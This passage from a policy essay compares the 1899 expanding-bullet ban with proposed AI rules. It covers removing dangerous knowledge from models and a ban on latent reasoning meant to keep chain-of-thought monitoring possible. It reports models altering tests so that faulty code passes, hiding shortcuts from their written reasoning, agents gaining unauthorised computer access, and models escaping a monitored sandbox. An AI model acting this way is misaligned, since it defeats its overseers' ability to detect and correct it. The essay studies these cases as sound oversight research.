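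The theory puts AI in the worst group because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies are building AI into nearly everything they do. But the evidence for such a firm prediction is rather thin, since the study behind the theory covers 24 technologies and only five cases fall in the worst group. One of those, biotechnology, has a treaty, although governments cannot properly verify it.

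The theory is also about how easily whole technologies can be controlled, and a single feature can be easier to control than the technology it belongs to. Firearms were in use everywhere in 1899, but a soft-point cartridge looked different from a jacketed one, and examining it revealed almost nothing else about the army that used it. Among AI features, interface behaviours probably come closest to this, because a tester can listen to a chatbot's voice without seeing its weights. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think that an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so general and widely available, but that governments might still prohibit particular uses.

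Integration also increases the loss when a ban removes useful features along with the dangerous one. Whether a ban would remove them depends on how easily the features can be separated, which researchers have begun to measure for learned abilities.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed telltale terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total. They then compared models with 6.9 billion weights trained on the filtered and unfiltered text.

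In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The questions were harmless stand-ins for questions about dangerous knowledge, so the results do not directly show how much less a filtered model would help an attacker.

Closely related subjects are harder to separate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered the training data by removing individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Token removal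 did make models somewhat worse at predicting biology papers, which is a more sensitive measure, but removing whole documents did more damage.

They also worked out how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model, compared with 1/30 when they filtered by document. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments.

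Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied the idea to models that read protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Performance hardly changed on other proteins and fell on viral ones, but most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Predictions for some other viral families were almost as good as before.

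Like the bullet ban, a rule against training on viral proteins would leave a gap, because a developer could comply fully and still release a model that predicts some viral mutations well.

Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A chatbot with a search tool might find such passages by itself, so a rule about training data may need a second rule about access permissions. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in this, because a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let its model consult it only when working for trusted users.

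### How long the removal lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so the removal of dangerous knowledge also has to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of training aimed at restoring the knowledge, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

That is less protection than it sounds. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars, and no more than about 80 for their own largest protein model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand extra steps of training cost little, but they expect the shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle. They note that one harmless set of documents and test questions on weapons-related subjects cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce. If they are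 right, filtering mainly stops people who lack the expertise to assemble such data. It would do much less against a government laboratory, or in fields where the data is public.

The alternative is unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses a particular ability. If a developer discovers a danger late, this is much cheaper than retraining the model from scratch. But according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), current methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings.

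Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering and unlearning with a third method. After every fifty ordinary training steps on filtered text, they added one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The first three columns of figures show how much less probability a model assigned to the correct answers than an unfiltered model did, so a good method has a high figure for medicine and low figures in the other two. The last column shows how much further training brought the model's predictions of medical text back to normal.

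| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Training needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Unlearning did the most damage to the model's performance in medicine. A regulator who tested only the finished model would have ranked unlearning as the best method, but its effect wore off almost as quickly as that of filtering alone. The effect of suppression lasted about twenty times as long as that of filtering, and suppression harmed performance in biology less than unlearning or token filtering did.

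Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion on which the model originally trained. Glarou and Jaggi made the knowledge much harder to restore than other methods had, but anyone with the weights and suitable text could still restore it with little additional training.

This matters less for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, because users can't retrain it without the developer's help. The main worry there is that the developer itself will restore the ability.

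### Building a removable part

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to confine certain abilities to separate parts of a model from the start. They added four small modules to a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, the shared part of the network learned from it only about half the time, and the other modules stayed switched off. To remove virology from the finished model, the researchers deleted its module.

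The result was close to what they got by training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and it took about a fifth of the computation. The removal also lasted about as well as with filtering and much better than with unlearning. The researchers repeated the test with models of up to 5 billion weights, and the separation improved with size.

Modules also worked better than filtering when the training text was badly labelled. When half of it had no label, filtering let much of the unwanted material through, and the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training. The modular model predicted such text only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through.

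Earlier versions of the idea weakened the model's useful abilities much more. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested several ways of confining biology to one part of a model trained on Wikipedia. It reports that with one of them, the fully trained model was only about as good, even on general knowledge, as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through training.

Confining a learned ability to a module would give lawmakers a distinct part of the model to regulate, much as the bullet's jacket did in the 1899 declaration. A rule could require a company to delete the virology module before it publishes a model's weights. The comparison is weaker for a company that runs the model itself, since it would keep the module and could switch it back on at any time.

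Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, no method may be able to separate them. In one of their smaller experiments, a model trained on children's stories, but none from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit", predicted stories in that category as well as an ordinary model 65 per cent of the way through its training. It had learned most of what it needed from stories about other things. The researchers suspect this carry-over matters less in larger models, where more of the remaining improvement comes from specialised knowledge. That is plausible for virology, which has its own facts and vocabulary, but less so for a skill that draws on everything a model knows about computer programs.

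### Finding a flaw and repairing it

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as facts about a particular virus. It has worked less well against tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. The same problem applies to the skill of finding flaws in software, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

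A program might copy a customer's name into a space 64 characters long without checking the length, so that a longer name spills into the neighbouring memory. Defenders and attackers both have to notice this flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and defenders will test their repair by entering a name that is too long. Up to that point, both need the same skill. Attackers then write code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine, and an AI developer might try to remove only the ability to write such code. But defenders sometimes write it too, to learn which flaws they should repair first.

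In cryptography the two uses are even closer together. People trust most ciphers because experts have tried to break them and failed. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, so trying every key takes up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, and a mathematician finds a shortcut that needs only 2⁶⁴. An attacker can use the shortcut as a practical place to start, and the designer learns from the same result that the cipher is too weak and may need a key twice as long. A model that could not find the shortcut would not help either of them.

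The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 present the same problem. If the companies had managed to remove their models' ability to find such weaknesses, attackers could not have used those models to find them. But the companies also would not have found them by testing the models, and the people responsible for the affected cryptography would have kept trusting it until someone else discovered the weaknesses.

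The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built doesn't settle whether cybersecurity skill can be separated from general coding ability. The module learned from security research papers, while the shared part of the network learned from a large amount of ordinary code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted security papers, but not whether it could find a flaw in a program. Deleting the module might remove the terminology and published techniques but leave much of the ability to read code closely.

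Anthropic, a commercial developer, has tried something similar. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. It described the model as notably better than its predecessor at advanced software engineering, while the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability to be about the same as before. If programming ability improved and cyber ability did not, the two may be partly separable. But Anthropic's announcement does not compare the model with a version trained without the reduction, so the difference may have had little to do with Anthropic's effort.

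Anthropic supplemented the reduction by releasing the model with software that detects and blocks requests that look like prohibited or high-risk cyber work. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme, which Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes as a way to make advanced abilities available to defenders. This approach restricts who can use the dangerous skills, because the company cannot cleanly separate them from useful ones. It fits the problem better than removal does, but it depends on Anthropic recognising an attacker who applies, and it would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

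Another difficulty is that a model may use more general abilities to do what a removed skill did. In cryptography, for example, a developer might remove everything a model knows about attacking ciphers, but a user could still give it the underlying equations as an ordinary mathematics problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could reassure rivals by building AI that lacks certain dangerous abilities. They note that such abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so a developer would have to keep removing them. A model without them could still do scientific research that somebody could turn into a weapon. A ban broad enough to prevent this might also stop the model from helping with beneficial research.

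### An invented example

Two questions about a ban are easy to confuse: whether the people it binds will keep it, and whether it reduces harm. A simple model separates them. Suppose the best allowed design is worth less to its owner than the banned one by an amount L, and the owner gains G when others also obey. Then:

- The owner keeps the ban if L < G.
- The ban reduces harm only if the design people switch to does less harm than the banned one.

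All the numbers that follow are made up. They start with bullets:

| Bullet | Value to the army | Harm to the person hit |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding (banned) | 100 | 10 |
| Early full metal jacket | 97 | 4 |
| Later full metal jacket that breaks up in the body | 99 | 8 |

An army that switches to the early jacketed bullet loses 3 points. If its enemy switches too, its own soldiers suffer 6 points less harm. Suppose the army counts each point of reduced harm as a gain of one point. It then gains more than it loses, so it keeps the ban, and harm falls by 6. An army that values stopping power more, as Britain did in 1899, might rate the early jacketed bullet at only 90. It would lose 10 points to gain 6, so it would refuse the ban. If its enemy had no expanding bullets to give up, it would gain nothing from the ban.

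When the later bullet becomes available, the first army's loss drops to 1 and its gain to 2. The army still obeys the ban, and doing so is easier, but the ban is less useful because harm is now only 2 points lower than it would be with expanding bullets.

Now take an AI agent that keeps a private memory file between tasks, the feature mentioned earlier as an example of substitution. Its developer could choose among four designs:

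| Design | Value to the developer | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory file | 100 | 10 |
| No file, but the agent emails notes to itself | 97 | 11 |
| Memory that staff can read and delete | 96 | 4 |
| No memory of any kind | 80 | 2 |

The emailed notes do slightly more harm than the file because they are scattered and harder to find. Suppose each developer gains 5 points if its rivals obey the ban, whichever version lawmakers choose.

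If a ban covered only memory files, the developer would switch to emailed notes, the most valuable design still allowed. It would lose 3 points by switching and gain 5 by complying, so it would comply, and harm would rise from 10 to 11. If the ban covered every kind of memory, the developer would lose 20 points, so it would break the rule or move elsewhere, and harm would stay at 10. If the ban covered any memory that staff cannot inspect, wherever the agent keeps it, the developer would lose 4 points, so it would comply, and harm would fall to 4.

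The third rule works because a good alternative exists and the wording rules out the bad one. Without that wording, the developer would choose emailed notes over the much safer memory if the notes were worth just one point more. Scharre and Lamberth similarly attribute part of the success of the ban on blinding lasers to the fact that armies could still use dazzlers.

The gain from others' restraint is probably smaller in AI than in war. An army has a direct interest in its enemy's choice of bullet because the enemy shoots at its soldiers. When a rival's AI agent does damage, most of the victims are likely to be that rival's customers or strangers. A developer might benefit from less competition or from public trust in the industry, but much of the harm it prevents by obeying would fall on other people. A government can make up the difference with a penalty. In the example, the expected penalty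 for breaking a ban on all memory would have to exceed 15 points, the loss of 20 minus the gain of 5.

The experiments give a rough idea of L for real features. A developer seems to lose little by removing virology from a general chatbot, because most users never ask about it and the model's other abilities survive. Removing the ability to find flaws in software would do more damage, because programmers would lose help in repairing them. A ban on that ability would also prevent less harm if attackers could turn to another model that kept it.

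## A test case: banning AI reasoning that people cannot read

Of the AI rules that people have seriously discussed, a ban on reasoning that people cannot read is probably the closest to the 1899 declaration. It would forbid a way of building a model and leave alone most of what the model can do. Its purpose would be to protect monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

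Supporters of such rules point to incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) opens with that case and argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

### How a model reasons in text

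A language model passes a vector, or long list of numbers, up through its layers for each fragment of text. At the top layer, it calculates a probability for every fragment it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. If asked to calculate 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. It can use the 340 later because the number is part of the text it reads.

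*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need a written chain of thought to solve hard problems. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upwards through the layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as the model's working memory.

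A second AI system can read this text and raise an alarm. Models have often written openly that they were about to exploit a flaw in their scoring, with phrases such as "Let's hack". *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes an experiment in which a model wrote that it intended to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access only to a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than those that read its reasoning.

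The text is still an incomplete record. A model may write down a plan because it can't finish the task otherwise, or only because it tends to, and training could remove that tendency. Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model has to write something, the text may contain the harmless part of its reasoning but not the incriminating part. A harmful action that takes little reasoning might leave no trace in the text.

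### How latent reasoning works and why developers might want it

In latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its top layer back in at the bottom as the next input, without converting it to text. It can do this many times before it writes a word.

A vector can carry much more information than a word. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses each word fragment from a list of about 50,000, so each choice conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Each of its vectors has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. The model can't use all that room, but a vector lets it avoid committing to one word when there are several promising next steps.

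Shibo Hao and colleagues built a latent reasoning system called Coconut from GPT-2 in 2024. They trained the model on problems with written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors, a few at a time. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got about 34 per cent right, compared with 43 per cent for the same model with written reasoning and 17 per cent with no reasoning. On logic puzzles that required searching many possible paths, it got 97 per cent right, compared with 78 per cent for written reasoning. It used about 8 steps instead of 25 on the mathematics and 14 instead of 49 on the puzzles.

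These results are mixed, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence of how latent reasoning would perform in a commercial model. But they show why the technique is attractive, since a company that could cut the number of steps by two-thirds without losing accuracy would save a great deal of money.

Delaney and colleagues call what a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". It corresponds to L in the earlier invented example, the amount a developer loses by switching to the best design a rule allows. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept reasoning readable, but each fears that a competitor will stop. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies might be enough. A larger tax might call for national rules, or for an international agreement if foreign companies would otherwise gain an advantage.

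Nobody has a good estimate of the tax for large models. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the three, lists measuring the tax as a priority for technical researchers. The post is more tentative than the policy paper. Its author still leans towards preserving readable reasoning but sees a real risk that the policies would backfire.

### Three ways to write the rule

A rule could ban the architecture that allows long latent reasoning, ban training that shapes what a model writes in its reasoning, or require a measured level of monitorability.

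| Rule | What someone has to check | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture ban | The design of the network | Before training | Permitted designs may also hide reasoning |
| Training ban | Training software and records | During training | Some pressure on the reasoning is indirect |
| Monitorability standard | Test results | After training | People can dispute the tests |

The architecture ban and the training ban are design-specific. The monitorability standard is closer to an effect-based rule, although unreadable reasoning is only a step towards harm, much as a bullet's expansion was under the 1899 ban.

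### Forbidding an architecture

The simplest architecture ban would prohibit models that feed their internal vectors back to their lower layers. An engineer could check for this by reading the model's code, and a company would know whether its design was legal before spending anything on training.

The AI industry already has a mild version of such a ban. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. It adds that other considerations may override this recommendation, so a company could adopt it and still build a latent reasoning model.

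A legal ban would have to be more exact, and it could easily cover the wrong systems. For example, many image generators refine a picture by passing internal numbers through the same network dozens of times. A literal reading of the ban might include them, although few people worry that image generators are secretly making plans.

The ban could also miss systems it was meant to cover. Suppose one developer builds a model that loops through its 100 layers four times before writing each fragment of text, and another builds a model with 400 layers and no loop. Both can carry out 400 layers of calculation per fragment, but only the looped model breaks the rule. Crozier raised the same objection to banning a bullet by its construction.

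A measure called opaque serial depth treats the two designs alike. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can carry out, one after another, without passing through readable text. Counting in layers, which is a simplification:

- An ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of about 100, however long its chain of thought, because each fragment it writes is readable.
- A model with 100 layers that takes 1,000 latent steps before writing has a depth of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

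A law could set a maximum depth. The 1899 text had no such numerical limit, and banned bullets that expand "easily" without saying how easily. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses Google DeepMind's measure of depth but does not propose a limit. Redwood wants companies to report the depths of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that are never released outside the company, because an unreadable design is easier to stop at that stage.

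Even this number is open to dispute, because engineers can sometimes rearrange a calculation so that it counts as shallower. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies publish their method, apply it to models whose weights anyone can download, and report the depths of their own models as multiples of the public models' depths. A company that used a trick to halve its own figure would have to use the same trick on the public models, so the ratio would hardly change.

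Depth also misses some of what people worry about. AI agents working together on a task can pass each other parts of their internal memory instead of written messages. This may add little to the depth, but nobody could read these exchanges. As with a jacketed bullet that turns over, the harm comes from something the rule doesn't cover. Redwood asks companies to disclose such communication separately.

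### Forbidding training that shapes the written reasoning

A model with an ordinary architecture can still write reasoning from which a reader learns very little. Training usually rewards a reasoning model for correct answers, regardless of how it reached them, so nothing directly pushes the model to make its chain of thought look good. If training also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave its misbehaviour out of the chain of thought while continuing to misbehave.

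Google reported a case of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

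According to the report passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have thought the penalty was working.

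If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46 (126 × 0.364), roughly four times as many. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts, although we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The model also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

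OpenAI has made a similar mistake. It says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought, but its software accidentally graded some of them. The company investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely reassuring and estimated that it reduced the reviewer's concern by 80 per cent.

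Two leading companies had a rule against this kind of training and broke it by accident. A soldier is unlikely to file the point off a bullet accidentally, but a software error can change what a training run rewards and go unnoticed for some time. A law that punished only deliberate violations would not cover what happened at either company. It might be more useful to require companies to check their training software automatically and report any accidents, since both companies learned something useful from theirs.

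The boundary of the ban would be harder to draw than these cases suggest. Korbak and colleagues list several pressures on a model's reasoning that don't involve grading it. Rewarding polite final answers may change the reasoning too, because largely the same weights produce both. A company that lets customers read the chain of thought may come under pressure to make it presentable. Even using a monitor's findings to fix flawed training tasks could, over many runs, favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor doesn't detect. A ban that covered all of this would forbid much ordinary training, including some safety work.

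A ban on training the chain of thought might also forbid process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as correct answers. This could teach models to reason more safely or make it easier to train them on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues think a firm commitment not to train the chain of thought could rule out a better safety method. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar concession, recommending only that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

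### Requiring a measured level of monitorability

A monitorability standard would let developers choose any architecture and training method, as long as people could still catch the finished model misbehaving. It best fits the purpose, which is to catch misbehaviour. It would be difficult to choose a test and to get people to accept the result.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, uses a score that multiplies the share of misbehaving runs a monitor catches by the share of innocent runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, as it should. But suppose one monitor catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent runs, while another catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. They get the same score:

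0.90 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The second monitor misses half as much misbehaviour as the first but raises twice as many false alarms. A bank might prefer the first and a nuclear laboratory the second, so a law that required a score of 0.85 would leave open the important choice between them.

The score also depends on what the tests cover. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. The model could have passed every monitorability test available at the time.

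Reporting is better than the tests might suggest, though still patchy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of the reasoning (how natural and how faithful it is) and two on how well monitoring works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had between them reported all four, but none had reported the full set on its own. Publishing all four therefore looks feasible.

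In 2026 safety researchers debated a stricter version online. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed at difficult sabotage tasks while a monitor watched, even after testers had tried hard to help it succeed. The monitor could use the chain of thought, the model's internal states or anything else the company normally used. People who think latent reasoning is harmless and people who think it is dangerous could both sign, since each side would expect the tests to prove it right. A company whose model succeeded at sabotage could either improve its monitor or return to a more readable design.

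Critics replied that people would argue endlessly about what counts as "a serious effort". Redwood Research, which proposes similar stress tests, describes several levels of effort, from a simple instruction to extra training. A model might pass at one level and fail at another. The delegates of 1899 also had trouble agreeing on what "hors de combat" meant.

The critics also worried that the decision would fall to a company that had already spent months and a fortune on the model and badly wanted to use it. The same argument would start again with every new model. Going back to an earlier architecture would mean repeating the whole training run, so the company would probably make a small repair and declare the problem solved, much as Britain had judged its own Mark IV acceptable.

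### Before or after the evidence

The proposal's supporters answered that a new architecture will be easier to remove once people can show that it made a model harder to monitor. It is hard to ask a company to give up a promising design because of a danger that nobody has measured. Crozier made the same complaint when the conference condemned the dum-dum without evidence.

The critics' best reply was that the evidence might come too late. The first model with a latent architecture might be no harder to read, but the architecture might let hidden reasoning improve faster from one model to the next. For example, suppose hidden reasoning ability, measured by the length of problem a model can solve without writing anything down, doubles with each generation of ordinary models but triples with each generation of latent ones.

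| Generation | Ordinary architecture | Latent architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 24 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 4 | 48 minutes | 162 minutes |

A test of the first generation would show no difference. By the third generation the difference would be obvious, but the company would already have designed its chips, software and later models around the new architecture. An architecture ban avoids this problem because it applies before anyone has invested much.

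Both arguments seem right about part of the problem, and they are compatible. Some of the critics wanted a commitment on architecture as well as on monitorability, partly because an architecture ban would make disputes over test results less frequent. They also thought latent reasoning might make a model more likely to scheme against its developers, and a test of whether a monitor can catch scheming would not measure that. But an architecture ban would help only if latent architectures were the main cause of hidden reasoning, and findings from late 2026 cast doubt on that.

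### Reasoning that disappears without a new architecture

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this difficulty as a safeguard. But by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI also said in its system card that monitorability had fallen. The company said, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

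The UK institute then published measurements covering several developers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model the institute had tested could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

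In a test, the institute also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models leave things out in normal use.

Another experiment gives some idea of how well overseers could catch misbehaviour if they could no longer read the reasoning. The institute told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The model was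 a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These tests don't show why hidden reasoning has improved. An OpenAI study that looked for causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without text when their pre-training has gone better, as measured by perplexity. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text more accurately. Perplexity is 4 if the model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-four chance, and 3 if it gives it a one-in-three chance.

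Some changes in architecture also improved hidden reasoning, which supports regulating architecture. But every developer tries to lower perplexity, because models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text well. A company could keep the ordinary transformer, obey a ban on latent loops and still produce models that do more of their reasoning without text each year. The models' opaque serial depth could stay the same, because depth limits how much a model could do without text but does not measure how well the model uses that capacity.

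A training ban would not fully solve this either. Wang and colleagues found that a model can get better at controlling what it writes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text from other models. Neither requires anyone to grade the chain of thought. The researchers call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

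The bullet ban was in a similar position once armies had pointed bullets. An architecture ban would still do more good than this comparison suggests. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes is short compared with the software projects of a day or more that AI agents now complete, and a long sabotage plan would probably need written working for some time. A loop that ran for thousands of steps could remove that need much faster than better pre-training does, so the ban would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it.

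This makes architecture more useful for deciding which models to test than for defining the whole rule. Redwood Research suggests a review about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new architecture or training method produces a leading model with much greater depth. Depth would work rather like the cut jacket in the 1899 declaration, as an easily recognised warning sign attached to a more general description. Unlike the declaration, this arrangement would still cover a model that became hard to monitor for an unforeseen reason, because that model would undergo the regular tests.

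### Reading internal states instead

If written reasoning is going to become less informative anyway, developers could put more effort into reading the vectors directly, which researchers call interpretability. One method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of internal numbers that appears when a model is, for example, being deceptive. Such tools don't depend on what a model writes, so they could in principle work on latent reasoning too. If they did, developers could adopt a more efficient architecture without giving up oversight.

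The tools for monitoring AI systems without visible reasoning are not ready. *Rogue AI agents* describes research at UK AISI in which probes for deception performed well at first, then got worse on larger models and harder tasks. The institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI's experiment with sparse circuits showed that it is difficult to link even a small model's parts to its behaviour, so a quick breakthrough is hard to count on.

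That is a reason to start early. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers develop ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. *Astra is hard to monitor* criticizes OpenAI for having no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring, although the company is increasing its investment in other methods.

The wording of a rule affects how much companies gain from interpretability research. If a monitorability standard lets the monitor use a model's internal states, a better probe could help a company pass, so the company has a direct reason to fund one. An architecture ban does not give it that reason, because a latent model would remain illegal even if people could read its vectors as easily as English. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem by recommending readable architectures only until interpretability provides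 similar insight. A law could include the same condition, but it would need an agreed test of when the tools were good enough. The 1899 declaration had no such condition, which made it harder to reopen in 1907.

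## AI laws that already prohibit particular features

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited a short list of AI practices since 2 February 2025. Most of these bans mix design, purpose, setting and effect in a single sentence. The table separates these elements for three of the bans, based on the text that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online.

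| Banned practice | Design | Purpose | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Distorting people's behaviour, though doing so without meaning to also counts | Any | A decision the person would not otherwise have made, with actual or likely significant harm |
| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV | Creating or expanding a facial recognition database | Any | None required |
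| Emotion recognition | Software that infers a person's emotions | Any except medical or safety reasons | Workplaces and educational institutions | None required |

The manipulation ban is the closest of the three to what Crozier wanted in 1899. It would cover a technique that nobody has invented yet, but an authority has to establish that the technique was used, that it distorted a decision and that harm resulted or was likely. Suppose a shopping app flashes a message too briefly for users to notice, and thousands of them buy a three-euro sticker pack they would not have bought otherwise. The message is subliminal and distorted their decisions, but the ban probably doesn't apply because losing three euros is not significant harm.

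The word "purposefully" causes another difficulty. A sales chatbot that its developer rewards for completed purchases might learn to invent deadlines without anyone at the company telling it to. The clause covers unintended distortion, but lawyers could still argue about whether a technique was purposefully deceptive if no person chose it.

The ban on scraping faces is much more like the 1899 declaration. It prohibits a way of building a database, and nobody has to prove that the database harmed anyone. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that indiscriminately copies faces from social media to build a database of several billion images. An inspector could confirm that a tool does this by reading its code and looking at what it collected.

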